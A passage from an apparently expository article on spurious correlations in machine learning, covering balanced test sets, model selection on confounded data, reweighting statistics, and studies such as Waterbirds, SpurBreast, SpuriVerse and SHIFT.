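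Salaudeen and colleagues then checked widely used datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The image datasets came from the DomainBed and WILDS collections, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). They also looked at Civil Comments, which contains two million public comments from news sites, and found that misleading correlations are a concern in text too. They list the few datasets that meet their conditions and suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change a correlation.

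Stanford HAI illustrates the danger with a model built to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on X-rays from any hospital that treats its patients the same way, so its scores at several hospitals could well fall on the line. But it would miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis.

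If accuracy on the line disappears whenever the conditions hold, a dataset that shows the line does not meet them. A missing line doesn't prove that the conditions hold, because very noisy labels might also remove it. The result also depends on which models a researcher plots. The three imaginary models that follow the background when they can't recognise the bird fall exactly on a line, even though the second test is balanced. A line can therefore appear because the test is too mild or because all the models rely on the confounder to the same extent.

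By this argument, the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues criticise can still be useful. If a dataset reproduces the change that a developer expects after release, and accuracy on the line holds for it, the developer can rely on the ordinary score to choose a model for that setting. But the developer can't conclude that the chosen model ignores the background.

In a follow-up paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for the opposite pattern within standard test sets. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, then looked for examples from a second setting that the best of those models tended to get wrong. The researchers also set aside the examples that models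 most often misclassified, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a misleading correlation. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

Anyone who searches a large test set for such examples will find some by chance. The result is more convincing because the subsets are large and, according to the researchers, the examples in them share a recognisable theme.

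A balanced average can hide the same pattern. Suppose a change raises a bird classifier's accuracy on aligned pictures from 90% to 99% and lowers it on conflicting ones from 80% to 75%. The 95:5 score rises from 89.5% to 97.8%, and the balanced score rises from 85% to 87%, even though the classifier has become worse on the conflicting pictures, which make up half of the balanced test set.

When the test reverses the correlation, the ranking of methods can reverse too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation on text, using three datasets and three ways of creating a misleading correlation. In all nine combinations, standard training scored higher on validation data with the training correlation, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but invariant risk minimisation scored higher on test data with the correlation inverted, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.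 If the inverted data exactly mirror the training proportions and the classes are equal in size, the balanced score is the average of the other two. Invariant risk minimisation would then also score higher on a balanced test wherever its lead on the inverted data was larger than standard training's lead on the validation data, which is certain for any lead above 11.7 points.

Developers who lack labels for new data sometimes estimate a model's accuracy from other signs, such as its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for making these estimates and found that they failed on datasets whose groups combine categories with strongly correlated attributes. The researchers also tried five of the methods on groups without a strong misleading correlation, the seven categories of the PACS image collection. The estimates ranked models fairly well there, with average rank correlations between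 0.64 and 0.79 (1 is a perfect ranking). The researchers conclude that misleading correlations play a key role in the failures, so developers can't count on such estimates to replace a balanced test.

### High validation scores and failed tests

Delzer and Bender studied a situation that is common in medicine, where researchers have few images, a strong confounder and a validation set with the same correlation as the training set. They used five two-class datasets:

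| Dataset | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

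For every dataset except Follicles, they took 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In their "symmetric" version, the confounder matched the label in 98% of each class, so each of the two conflicting groups had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Follicles was too small to rearrange, so they kept its natural proportions, with about 82% of its 1,507 pictures aligned.

The test sets for Squares, CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17 have equal numbers from all four groups, between 400 and 4,850 pictures each. The CelebA Blond test set is unbalanced, and its smallest group has only 165 of its 20,260 pictures. Delzer and Bender therefore used group-averaged accuracy as their main measure and also reported worst-group accuracy.

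They trained a standard network on each dataset for up to 300 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. All the networks scored well on the training and validation data but did poorly on the conflicting groups in the test data, with worst-group accuracy below 10% in several cases. Many networks had classified the conflicting training pictures perfectly, so they had memorised those few pictures without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

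A model that used only the confounder would have 98% accuracy on the symmetric validation set, 50% group-averaged accuracy on the test set and 0% accuracy on its worst group. The networks relied almost exclusively on the confounder when it was simple, as in Squares and CelebA Smiling. They relied on it less in CelebA Blond, where a network has to infer gender from several features, such as beard, hairstyle and chin. This fits the idea that a confounder does the most harm when it is easy to learn.

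They also made an asymmetric version with only one rare group. One class had equal numbers of pictures with each confounder value, while 98% of the pictures in the other class shared one value. A network using only the confounder would score 74% on validation, so a network has to learn something about the intended feature to do well. Group-averaged accuracy tended to be higher in this version.

A model can have a high biased score and still fail completely on one group. Suppose a network classifies smiles perfectly, except that it always answers "not smiling" when it sees an opaque watermark. It gets every smiling face with an opaque watermark wrong. If opaque watermarks are rare among the smiling faces and common among the others, it scores 99% on the asymmetric validation set and 75% on group-averaged accuracy.

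### Choosing settings on confounded data

Choosing settings by validation score, a step called model selection, can undo a training method designed to avoid shortcuts.

Suppose a developer uses Delzer and Bender's 200 symmetric validation pictures to choose between two networks. The first uses only the confounder and gets 196 right, missing only four. The second uses only the intended feature, with 97% accuracy in every group, and gets 194 right. The developer keeps the first network, although it would score 50% on a balanced test and the second would score 97%.

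The same problem arises when choosing the strength of a penalty. If a stronger penalty makes the network rely less on the background, its score on confounded data will usually fall, so a developer who chooses by that score will tend to pick the weakest penalty or none. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a developer with only the ordinary validation scores would have rejected invariant risk minimisation in all nine cases.

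A developer who knows the groups can average the validation accuracies over them, as Delzer and Bender did when tuning most of the correction methods in their study. But with two validation pictures in a conflicting group, each picture changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5 points. A network that is right on half of all conflicting pictures has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four conflicting validation pictures right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce a network this poor, and the results are independent, there is a nearly three in four chance that at least one network will get all four right. Delzer and Bender call the shortage of conflicting pictures a significant obstacle to using these methods in safety-critical work.

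Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by using the balanced validation set in Waterbirds, though they conceded that developers would not normally have one. This matters because about 600 of the 1,199 validation pictures are conflicting, compared with only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. A researcher who uses the validation set to choose a setting therefore has far more evidence that the background is unreliable than the training data provide.

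Balanced validation data is also enough to repair a model directly. Deep feature reweighting takes a network trained in the standard way and retrains only its last layer on data with equal group sizes. Delzer and Bender report that in the method's original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set was enough to match methods such as Group DRO. The Waterbirds validation set is about that large before balancing. A developer with such a set could train on part of it, so a more complicated method tuned on balanced validation data should have to beat deep feature reweighting.

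Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method for unfamiliar data is incomplete without a strategy for model selection. For example, a method with an adjustable penalty is of little use to someone who has no way to choose the penalty. DomainBed therefore compares methods under three selection criteria.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* reports that, on Colored MNIST, the specialised methods did better than standard training only when the researchers chose models directly on the test set. According to the study, most papers that propose such methods choose models this way, although it is unrealistic and defeats much of the purpose. The researchers suggest that this reliance on test data may be one reason the methods did poorly in their own clinical experiments, where they did not use it to choose models.

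These results complicate the dispute over accuracy on the line. If a specialised method fails to beat standard training, the method may not work, the test may be too mild, or the researchers may have chosen the method's settings using data that reward the shortcut. A balanced test set addresses only the problem of a mild test.

Researchers can also tune on balanced data from a different task. In their 13-pair experiment, Plumb and colleagues chose each method's settings by its balanced accuracy on one pair, bottles and people, with the aligned share at 95%. They then compared the methods across all the pairs they had kept. This is closer to what a developer could do in practice. A developer with one well-understood confounder might reuse the settings for others, which works only if settings that suit one confounder also suit the rest.

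Another option is to ask an expert, as in counterfactual knowledge distillation, which improved models most consistently in the study by Delzer and Bender. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If a face is still not smiling but has a stronger watermark, the network must have responded to the watermark, and the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. The researchers chose the number of further training passes by how often the teacher agreed with the network, so they didn't need group labels.

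The teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on a balanced version of the same dataset. It stood in for a human expert, on the assumption that an expert could classify even the unusual pictures accurately. That assumption is plausible for smiles but less certain for tissue samples. If the expert has learned to associate a hospital's colour cast with cancer, the altered pictures will carry that mistake into the training data.

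The other four methods in the study required the confounder value of each picture. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these values automatically by grouping pictures according to which parts had influenced the network. For some datasets they found usable groups only after extensive adjustment, guided by what they already knew about the confounder. They doubt that someone who did not know what the confounder was, or whether there was one, could have done the same.

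## Building a balanced test set and knowing what it covers

A developer who doesn't trust the confounded score needs a test set in which bird and background are unrelated. Birdwatchers' photos won't provide one, because most ducks in them are on water. The developer can make or collect more pictures of the rare combinations, discard pictures of the common ones, or keep the set as it is and calculate the score differently.

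### Ways to build one

Making the pictures gives the most control, but most of the work is separating each bird from its background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that an annotator spent a little over four hours marking rough outlines on 287 Waterbirds pictures, or about 50 seconds each. At that rate, 1,000 pictures would take about 14 hours. Cutting and pasting works for birds, but it is less reliable for moving a tumour from one MRI scan into a scan from a different machine.

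Collecting real pictures avoids pasting but takes longer. If 5% of the available pictures are conflicting, a developer has to look through about 10,000 to find 500.

An easier option is to hold the confounder constant. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. In the training pictures, the cats appear with sofas and beds and the dogs with benches and bikes. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. A shelf can't help a model tell cats from dogs, so the test is balanced without any pictures of dogs on sofas. But shelves are new to the model, so a low score could mean either that it relied on the sofas or that it performs poorly in unfamiliar surroundings.

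If the developer already has some conflicting pictures, they can discard aligned ones until there are equal numbers of each. They can also keep all the pictures and average the group accuracies, as Nam and colleagues did for CelebA.

The last option is reweighting. Makar and colleagues give each example with label y and confounder value v the weight

u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

Each combination of label and confounder is weighted by how common it would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it actually is. If the two labels are equally common and so are the two backgrounds, the weighted accuracy equals the average of the four group accuracies, but otherwise it can differ. At the Waterbirds training proportions, landbirds on land get 57% of the total weight under reweighting and 25% under group averaging.

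### What 1,000 pictures can show

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test pictures at 95:5, with equal classes, so only 50 are conflicting. If a model gets 60% of those right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points, and the 95% interval is about ±14 points. With 500 conflicting pictures, the interval would be about ±4 points.

Suppose the model also gets 98% of the aligned pictures right, so its balanced score is 79%. The precision of that score depends on how the developer obtained it:

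| Test set | Pictures used | 95% interval, conflicting accuracy | 95% interval, balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5, reweighted or averaged over groups | 1,000 | ±14 points | ±6.8 points |
| 95:5, cut down to 50:50 | 100 | ±14 points | ±7.1 points |
| Built as 50:50 | 1,000 | ±4 points | ±2.2 points |

Throwing away 900 aligned pictures barely reduces the precision of the balanced score, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 conflicting ones. A developer with money for more test pictures should therefore spend it on conflicting ones.

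The weights show the same problem. Each aligned group makes up 47.5% of the set but would make up 25% if the two attributes were independent, so each of its pictures gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53. Each conflicting group makes up 2.5%, so each of its pictures gets a weight of 10 and counts as much as 19 aligned pictures.

Statisticians summarise the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

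1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

With equal classes and the same aligned share p in each, this simplifies to 4p(1 − p)N. A thousand pictures are then equivalent to about 78 balanced ones if 98% are aligned, and to about 20 if 99.5% are.

Even 190 is too high for this model, because the formula assumes that results are equally variable on all pictures. The model is nearly always right on aligned pictures and often wrong on conflicting ones, so its reweighted score is about as precise as a score from 110 pictures in a balanced set. Makar and colleagues note that reweighted estimates typically have high variance. Their penalty partly makes up for this in training, but no similar remedy exists for a test score.

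### When a combination is missing

If the data contain no waterbirds on land, P(y, v) is zero for that group and its weight is undefined. Makar and colleagues rule this out with their overlap assumption, but code that computes the weights may not report an error when the assumption fails.

Suppose all 1,000 test pictures are aligned, half of them landbirds. Each of the two groups present is half of the set, so its pictures get a weight of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The program never divides by zero because it calculates weights only for pictures that exist. If it then rescales the weights to add up to one, every picture counts equally, and a model that uses only the background scores 100%, which the developer would mistake for a balanced score.

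Before rescaling, the weights should add up to the number of pictures. Here they add up to only 500, because half of the balanced distribution has no pictures. Averaging over the groups that are present fails in the same way.

### A balanced test from hospital scans

Won and colleagues dealt with this problem in SpurBreast by choosing the test patients first. They started with scans of more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer, all from one hospital. Each scan has about 250 two-dimensional slices. The model must tell slices that show a tumour from those that don't, and the researchers discarded the slices in between.

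The test set contains both kinds of slice from each of 150 randomly chosen patients, 6,788 images in all. The confounded training and validation sets, including those split by the scanner's field strength, came from other patients.

Each test patient's scan supplies slices both with and without the tumour, so a model can't use the patient's age or scanner to tell them apart. This roughly balances the test set for every property of the patient or machine, including unrecorded ones, as long as the proportion of tumour slices doesn't vary systematically between patients. It doesn't balance features that differ within a scan, such as a slice's depth in the breast.

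The published results are consistent with this. The network trained on data confounded with field strength classified 62% of the tumour slices and 41% of the tumour-free slices correctly. (The paper calls these figures predictive values, but they average to the overall accuracy, as accuracies on two classes of equal size would.) Won and colleagues say the network labelled every image from the weaker scanners as a tumour. If so, the weaker scanners produced 62% of the tumour slices and 59% of the others, so field strength and tumour status were close to independent.

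They repeated the procedure with other properties. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50, a standard image network:

| Property that separated the classes in training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 random patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical orientation of the image | 100% | 52% |

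All five properties matched the label perfectly in training, but only two reduced the network's performance to chance. Field strength was the more realistic of these two, but a developer who inspected the images would probably not have suspected it, because people can't tell the two field strengths apart by eye. Won and colleagues examined more than 100 recorded features, but many had too many missing values or too few patients in one category to build a split.

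In the orientation experiment, the network correctly classified 4% of the tumour slices and 100% of the others, so it must have predicted "no tumour" almost every time. That would happen if orientation were constant across the test images, like the shelves in MetaShift. A network that relied on orientation would then still score only at chance.

These scores are less precise than the number of images suggests, because each test patient contributes about 45 slices that resemble each other. Treating 6,788 slices as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1 point around an accuracy of 80%. If a network always classified either all of a patient's slices correctly or all of them incorrectly, the interval would be more than ±6 points.

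### Confounders that nobody labelled

Most test sets can't match people with themselves in this way. Their builders instead balance the confounders they have labelled, but *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the misleading correlations in the data.

An unlabelled confounder can even hide a model's reliance on a labelled one. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer. In one version, the amount is the log-odds that the feature points to the right label. Take the car task from UrbanCars, and suppose the car's own appearance contributes 1.5, the background 2 and the nearby object 2. If the appearance points the right way, the model is correct whenever the total is positive:

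| | Both typical | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses all three features | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Model no longer uses the object | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

A developer who knows only about the background might build a test in which half of the backgrounds are unusual and all of the objects are typical. The first model gives the background more weight than the car, but it still gets every car in this test right because the object makes up for the misleading background. If the developer later finds and removes the object shortcut, the score on the same test falls to 50%.

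Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect because dealing with one shortcut makes another more damaging. In Alavi's model, the total for the worst group always rises when training removes a shortcut, here from −2.5 to −0.5, even if another group gets worse. The formula predicted the direction of the change in 99.4% of 19,200 simulated comparisons, although the simulated data came from the same simplified model. Alavi reports the same pattern in deep networks trained on images.

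Balancing both confounders solves this case, but every extra two-valued confounder doubles the number of groups. If background and object each match the label in 95% of pictures, independently, then both fail to match it in only two or three pictures in 1,000.

Small groups also produce correlations by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all examples. The probability that it takes the same value in all n examples of a class is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 512 for ten examples. Images have so many features that some will probably match. Their argument concerns training data, but it also applies to a test group of ten pictures, which might all happen to be dark or show the bird facing left.

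### Wrong labels and harder pictures

A few wrong labels can badly distort the accuracy measured on a small group. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures at 95:5, suppose annotators gave 1% of the birds the wrong label, at random. About nine or ten aligned pictures would then look conflicting, because a waterbird on water, for example, would be counted as a landbird on water. Only about 50 pictures really are conflicting, so 16% of the apparent conflicting group would be mislabelled, and a perfect bird classifier would score only 84% on it.

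If the annotators instead recorded 1% of the backgrounds wrongly, the same number of aligned pictures would move into the conflicting group, but with correct bird labels. A model that uses only the background would get those pictures right and score 16% on the group, when it should score zero. Errors in the confounder therefore make shortcut models look better, rather than making good models look worse as label errors do.

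Waterbirds partly avoids this problem. Its birds come from CUB, where about 4% of the species labels are wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). But Sagawa and colleagues chose each background after the bird had its label, so the wrong labels aren't concentrated in the conflicting groups. Many of them probably don't matter either, because gulls, terns and mallards all count as waterbirds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021), and confusing two of those species leaves the label unchanged. Jo and colleagues also report results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so readers can check whether the errors affect a comparison.

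Rare combinations may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. For example, a photographer who finds a duck in a forest may get only a distant view of it through branches. Equal group sizes don't fix this. *Mind the Tail* (2026) shows how much the choice of pictures within a group can matter in training data. It describes several ways to select a small subset of Waterbirds with the same number of pictures from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with random selection, 64.0% with easy pictures and 52.2% with difficult ones.

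A developer can check whether the conflicting test pictures are harder by testing a second model that had no shortcut to learn. The networks that Won and colleagues trained on random patients serve this purpose. If such a model also does worse on the conflicting pictures, part of the gap comes from the pictures.

### Pasted and generated pictures

Artificial pictures can make all groups equally hard, but editing may introduce new clues or damage the image of the object being classified, such as a bird. If a developer uses real photographs for the aligned groups and generated ones for the conflicting groups, a drop in accuracy could come from the unusual background or from the generator's style. Editing the pictures in every group removes that difference between the groups. In Waterbirds, for example, every bird is pasted onto a background.

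An image generator may also change the bird while it changes the background. Developers often use a second model to reject bad edits, and Alavi studies what happens when this validator accepts an edit that altered the content. In one simulation with otherwise noiseless data, a single bad edit among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, because the model could fit that example only by relying on the shortcut. In a test set, a single bad edit would make a good model get only that picture wrong.

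Alavi's remedy is to have people check a random sample of the accepted edits and calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If they check 100 pictures and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. To lower the limit to 1%, they would need to check about 300 and again find no mistakes. The check can't reveal a shortcut that no one thought to make an edit for.

### Benchmarks that disagree

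Since every test set has its own flaws, a training method might do well on one and badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that this happens often. The paper compared the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods on several benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with results on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, a set of photos of objects in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting, was the second worst on NICO++.

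Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to repair.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies, so that the benchmark can separate them.
- The benchmark must agree with others that pose a similar problem, and agree less with those that don't.

The third requirement needs a way to measure similarity. The strength of the correlation isn't enough, because a model may be unable to see the confounder or may find the intended feature just as easy. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

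K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model) ]

A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot in the worst group. When K is near zero, the group is either hard for some other reason or not hard at all.

Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds raised K, while adding noise to the backgrounds or replacing them with plain grey lowered it. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds built with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same K as the original.

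| Benchmark | K | Spread of group accuracies, standard training | Spread of worst-group accuracies between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | 5.8 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ordinary objects, meets none of the three requirements. MultiNLI meets only the first two. This explains much of the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++. On NICO++, reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group less probable, so a method that removes shortcuts well can improve results only slightly there.

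Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. The evidence for this is modest. Following the advice gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, but some of the gains were under a point. On MetaShift, it led to a method that scored 72.3%, while the method with the best average over valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. The best method on Waterbirds isn't stable either, since a method called LISA comes first in the researchers' own runs. Calculating K also requires group labels, and K becomes less reliable when those labels contain errors.

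Salaudeen and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that many popular benchmarks lack the shift that would make a shortcut harmful. Both papers imply that a developer should check that standard training fails on a new test set before using it to compare remedies. However, a set on which standard training succeeds may still be a sound test of one particular model, because a model can pass a balanced test by not using the confounder.

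### Correlations found in existing models

The benchmarks above start from a chosen confounder. Developers can't easily choose one for a large vision-language model, because nobody has labelled the backgrounds and objects in its training data, and its aligned share for any pair of features is unknown. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead work backwards from the model's mistakes.

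GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. It was then asked which of these mistakes a misleading feature might explain, and it picked 1,717. Human annotators accepted 194 of those. In one kind of mistake, a model says it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the image shows the sun shining.

For each accepted mistake, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present. This left 124 correlations, each with one original image and ten generated ones that contain the feature.

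These paired images apply the idea of a balanced test to a single question, because the answer is always "sunny" and the umbrella appears in half of them. But ten images per side is a small sample. A model that is right half of the time with or without the umbrella would show a drop of at least 30 points by luck about 13% of the time. If three such models had independent results, at least one would show this drop about a third of the time. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be accidental, although human annotators had already judged them plausible.

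Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. The best answered 37.9% of the original questions correctly, while guessing would give 40.7%. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to the researchers choosing only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, because they suggest that these models make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4o. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

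A warning about misleading features in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training on the generated images worked better, even for correlations that the model had not seen in that training:

| Model | Training | Unseen misleading questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | None | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | On misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% |
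| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | On misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |

The first column of scores comes entirely from images in which the usual association gives the wrong answer, so it works like a reversed test. A developer who looked only at that column would miss a loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues take the loss as a sign that the models rely on these associations for part of their normal accuracy. The models may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would raise scores on misleading images and lower them on the rest. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced the loss to between 7 and 9 points, but lowered scores on the misleading questions by 9 to 14 points.

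## When the training data contain no counterexamples

The Waterbirds training set includes 240 conflicting pictures. Without them, the data would be fully confounded, meaning that the background would predict the label perfectly, as the type of scanner did in the breast scans of Won and colleagues. A model trained on such data can still be scored on a balanced test, but the score is harder to interpret, because the model could fit the training data equally well using either the bird or the background.

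### A choice that nobody specified

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call a problem underspecified when any of several features would let a model reach 100% accuracy on the training set. In their example, an object's shape and colour always go together in the training set but vary independently in the test set. They point out that people, rather than the data, define the task, so any feature that fits the training set perfectly could be the target. Someone who chooses the target after training can therefore always make the model fail by picking the feature that is hardest for it to learn.

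One objection to the balanced test is that it seems to penalize a network for learning the wrong feature when nothing in its training showed which feature was right. Suppose a developer trains a network on landbirds on land, labelled 0, and waterbirds on water, labelled 1. The network learns the background and scores 50% when the developer tests it on classifying the birds. If the developer had wanted a background classifier, the same network, trained in the same way, would have scored 100% on the same pictures.

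### Scoring the same predictions twice

The developer can learn more from a balanced test by scoring the same answers a second time, with the background as the right answer. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend this to find out which feature a model has learned. The model should be accurate on that feature and close to chance on the others.

With two classes and a test set that is half aligned, the two scores depend only on A and C, the accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples. On an aligned picture, the bird and the background call for the same answer, so accuracy against the background is also A. On a conflicting picture, an answer that is wrong about the bird is right about the background, so accuracy against the background is 1 − C:

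label accuracy = (A + C)/2

confounder accuracy = (A + 1 − C)/2

Subtracting the second score from the first gives C − 1/2, and adding them gives A + 1/2, so a developer with both scores can work out A and C.

| Model | Label accuracy | Confounder accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird | 100% | 50% | +50 |
| Uses only the background | 50% | 100% | −50 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
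| Does the opposite of what the background suggests | 50% | 0% | +50 |

The last three models have the same label accuracy but can be distinguished by their second scores. The difference alone would not distinguish all the models, because it is the same for the first and last.

Since A can't exceed 100%, the two accuracies can't add up to more than 150%. A training method given only fully confounded data produces the same model whichever target the developer had in mind, so its average accuracy over the two possible targets is at most 75%. If the model gets 93% of the birds right, it can get at most 57% of the backgrounds right. No training method can raise the average above 75% without some information about which target is intended.

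### What the score is good for

The objection is reasonable if the score is meant to show how well a method learned from its data. But a hospital about to use a model needs to know how the model will behave, whether the method or the data is to blame for its errors. No hospital could use the scanner-dependent network of Won and colleagues, even though the training data contained no counterexamples to the rule it learned.

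The score also shows which rule a network tends to learn when several fit the training data equally well. Mucsányi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks tended to learn colour over size, size over shape, and shape over orientation, regardless of architecture or training algorithm. The proposed explanation is simplicity bias. The experimenters estimated a feature's simplicity from the smallest number of parameters a network needs to memorise training labels determined by that feature. If colour and orientation match perfectly in training, a network will probably do well on a balanced test of colour and badly on a balanced test of orientation.

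People also have preferences, which can differ from a network's. According to the textbook, people still recognise a cat when its texture changes because they go by its overall shape, but popular image networks fail to recognise it. A balanced test therefore measures whether the network's preference matches the developer's.

The most practical use of the test is to find out whether outside information can change that preference, and a small amount can be enough. Suppose a developer trains two models on fully confounded pictures. One uses the bird and the other uses the background, they disagree on every conflicting picture, and the bird model is right on 90% of those. If the developer labels five conflicting pictures and keeps the model that gets more of them right, the chance of keeping the background model is below 1%. The hard part is training the bird model, because ordinary training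 tends to produce the background model.

Mucsányi and colleagues warn that papers often claim to solve the fully confounded case without extra information, but usually rely on a hidden source of it. Choosing settings on a balanced validation set would be one such source. A reader who sees a high score on a balanced test set for a model trained on fully confounded data should therefore look for where the extra information came from.

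A low score may only mean that the intended task is hard, so it needs to be compared with the score of a model of the same kind trained on balanced data. For example, the networks that Won and colleagues trained on random patients scored about 80% on the test where the confounded networks scored 52% and 55%. The reference model has information that the other models lack, so its score shows what is achievable but isn't a fair standard for judging them.

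### Professors and nurses

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports an early language-model experiment with confounded training data and a balanced test set. It used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a linear one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters.

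The paper argues that methods for removing shortcuts should not depend on training examples that conflict with the shortcut, because sometimes none exist, for instance when each class comes from a different source. A similar worry applies to language models trained on human feedback, since a supervisor's approval and good behaviour may predict the training reward equally well. The paper adds that a signal is a problem if nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts the label.

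Their method, SHIFT, gets its outside information from a person. It first breaks the model's internal activity down into features, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to find parts that people can often interpret. It then has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
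3. Switch off the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same confounded data.

The first step found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women, and switched all 55 off. They used no additional labelled biographies.

They scored every classifier against both profession and gender. The aligned and conflicting accuracies below follow from those two scores.

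| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Aligned | Conflicting | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept scores only | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

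The gender score shows that the original classifier is a fairly good gender classifier, although its profession score alone might make it look like a weak profession classifier. It follows gender in about three quarters of the conflicting biographies. The last row shows that the professions aren't hard to tell apart. SHIFT without further training closes 86% of the gap between the first and last rows, and further training closes the rest.

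A developer with only a fully confounded test set would see just the "aligned" column. The original classifier comes first there, seven points ahead of the one trained on balanced data.

The method in the second row lets the classifier use only the similarity between a biography and a list of concepts. The outside information is the choice of concepts. The researchers also tried switching off individual neurons, but could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used the test set's gender labels to choose 55 neurons, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. The same procedure with 55 features gave 88.5%, equal to the accuracy from choosing features by human judgement.

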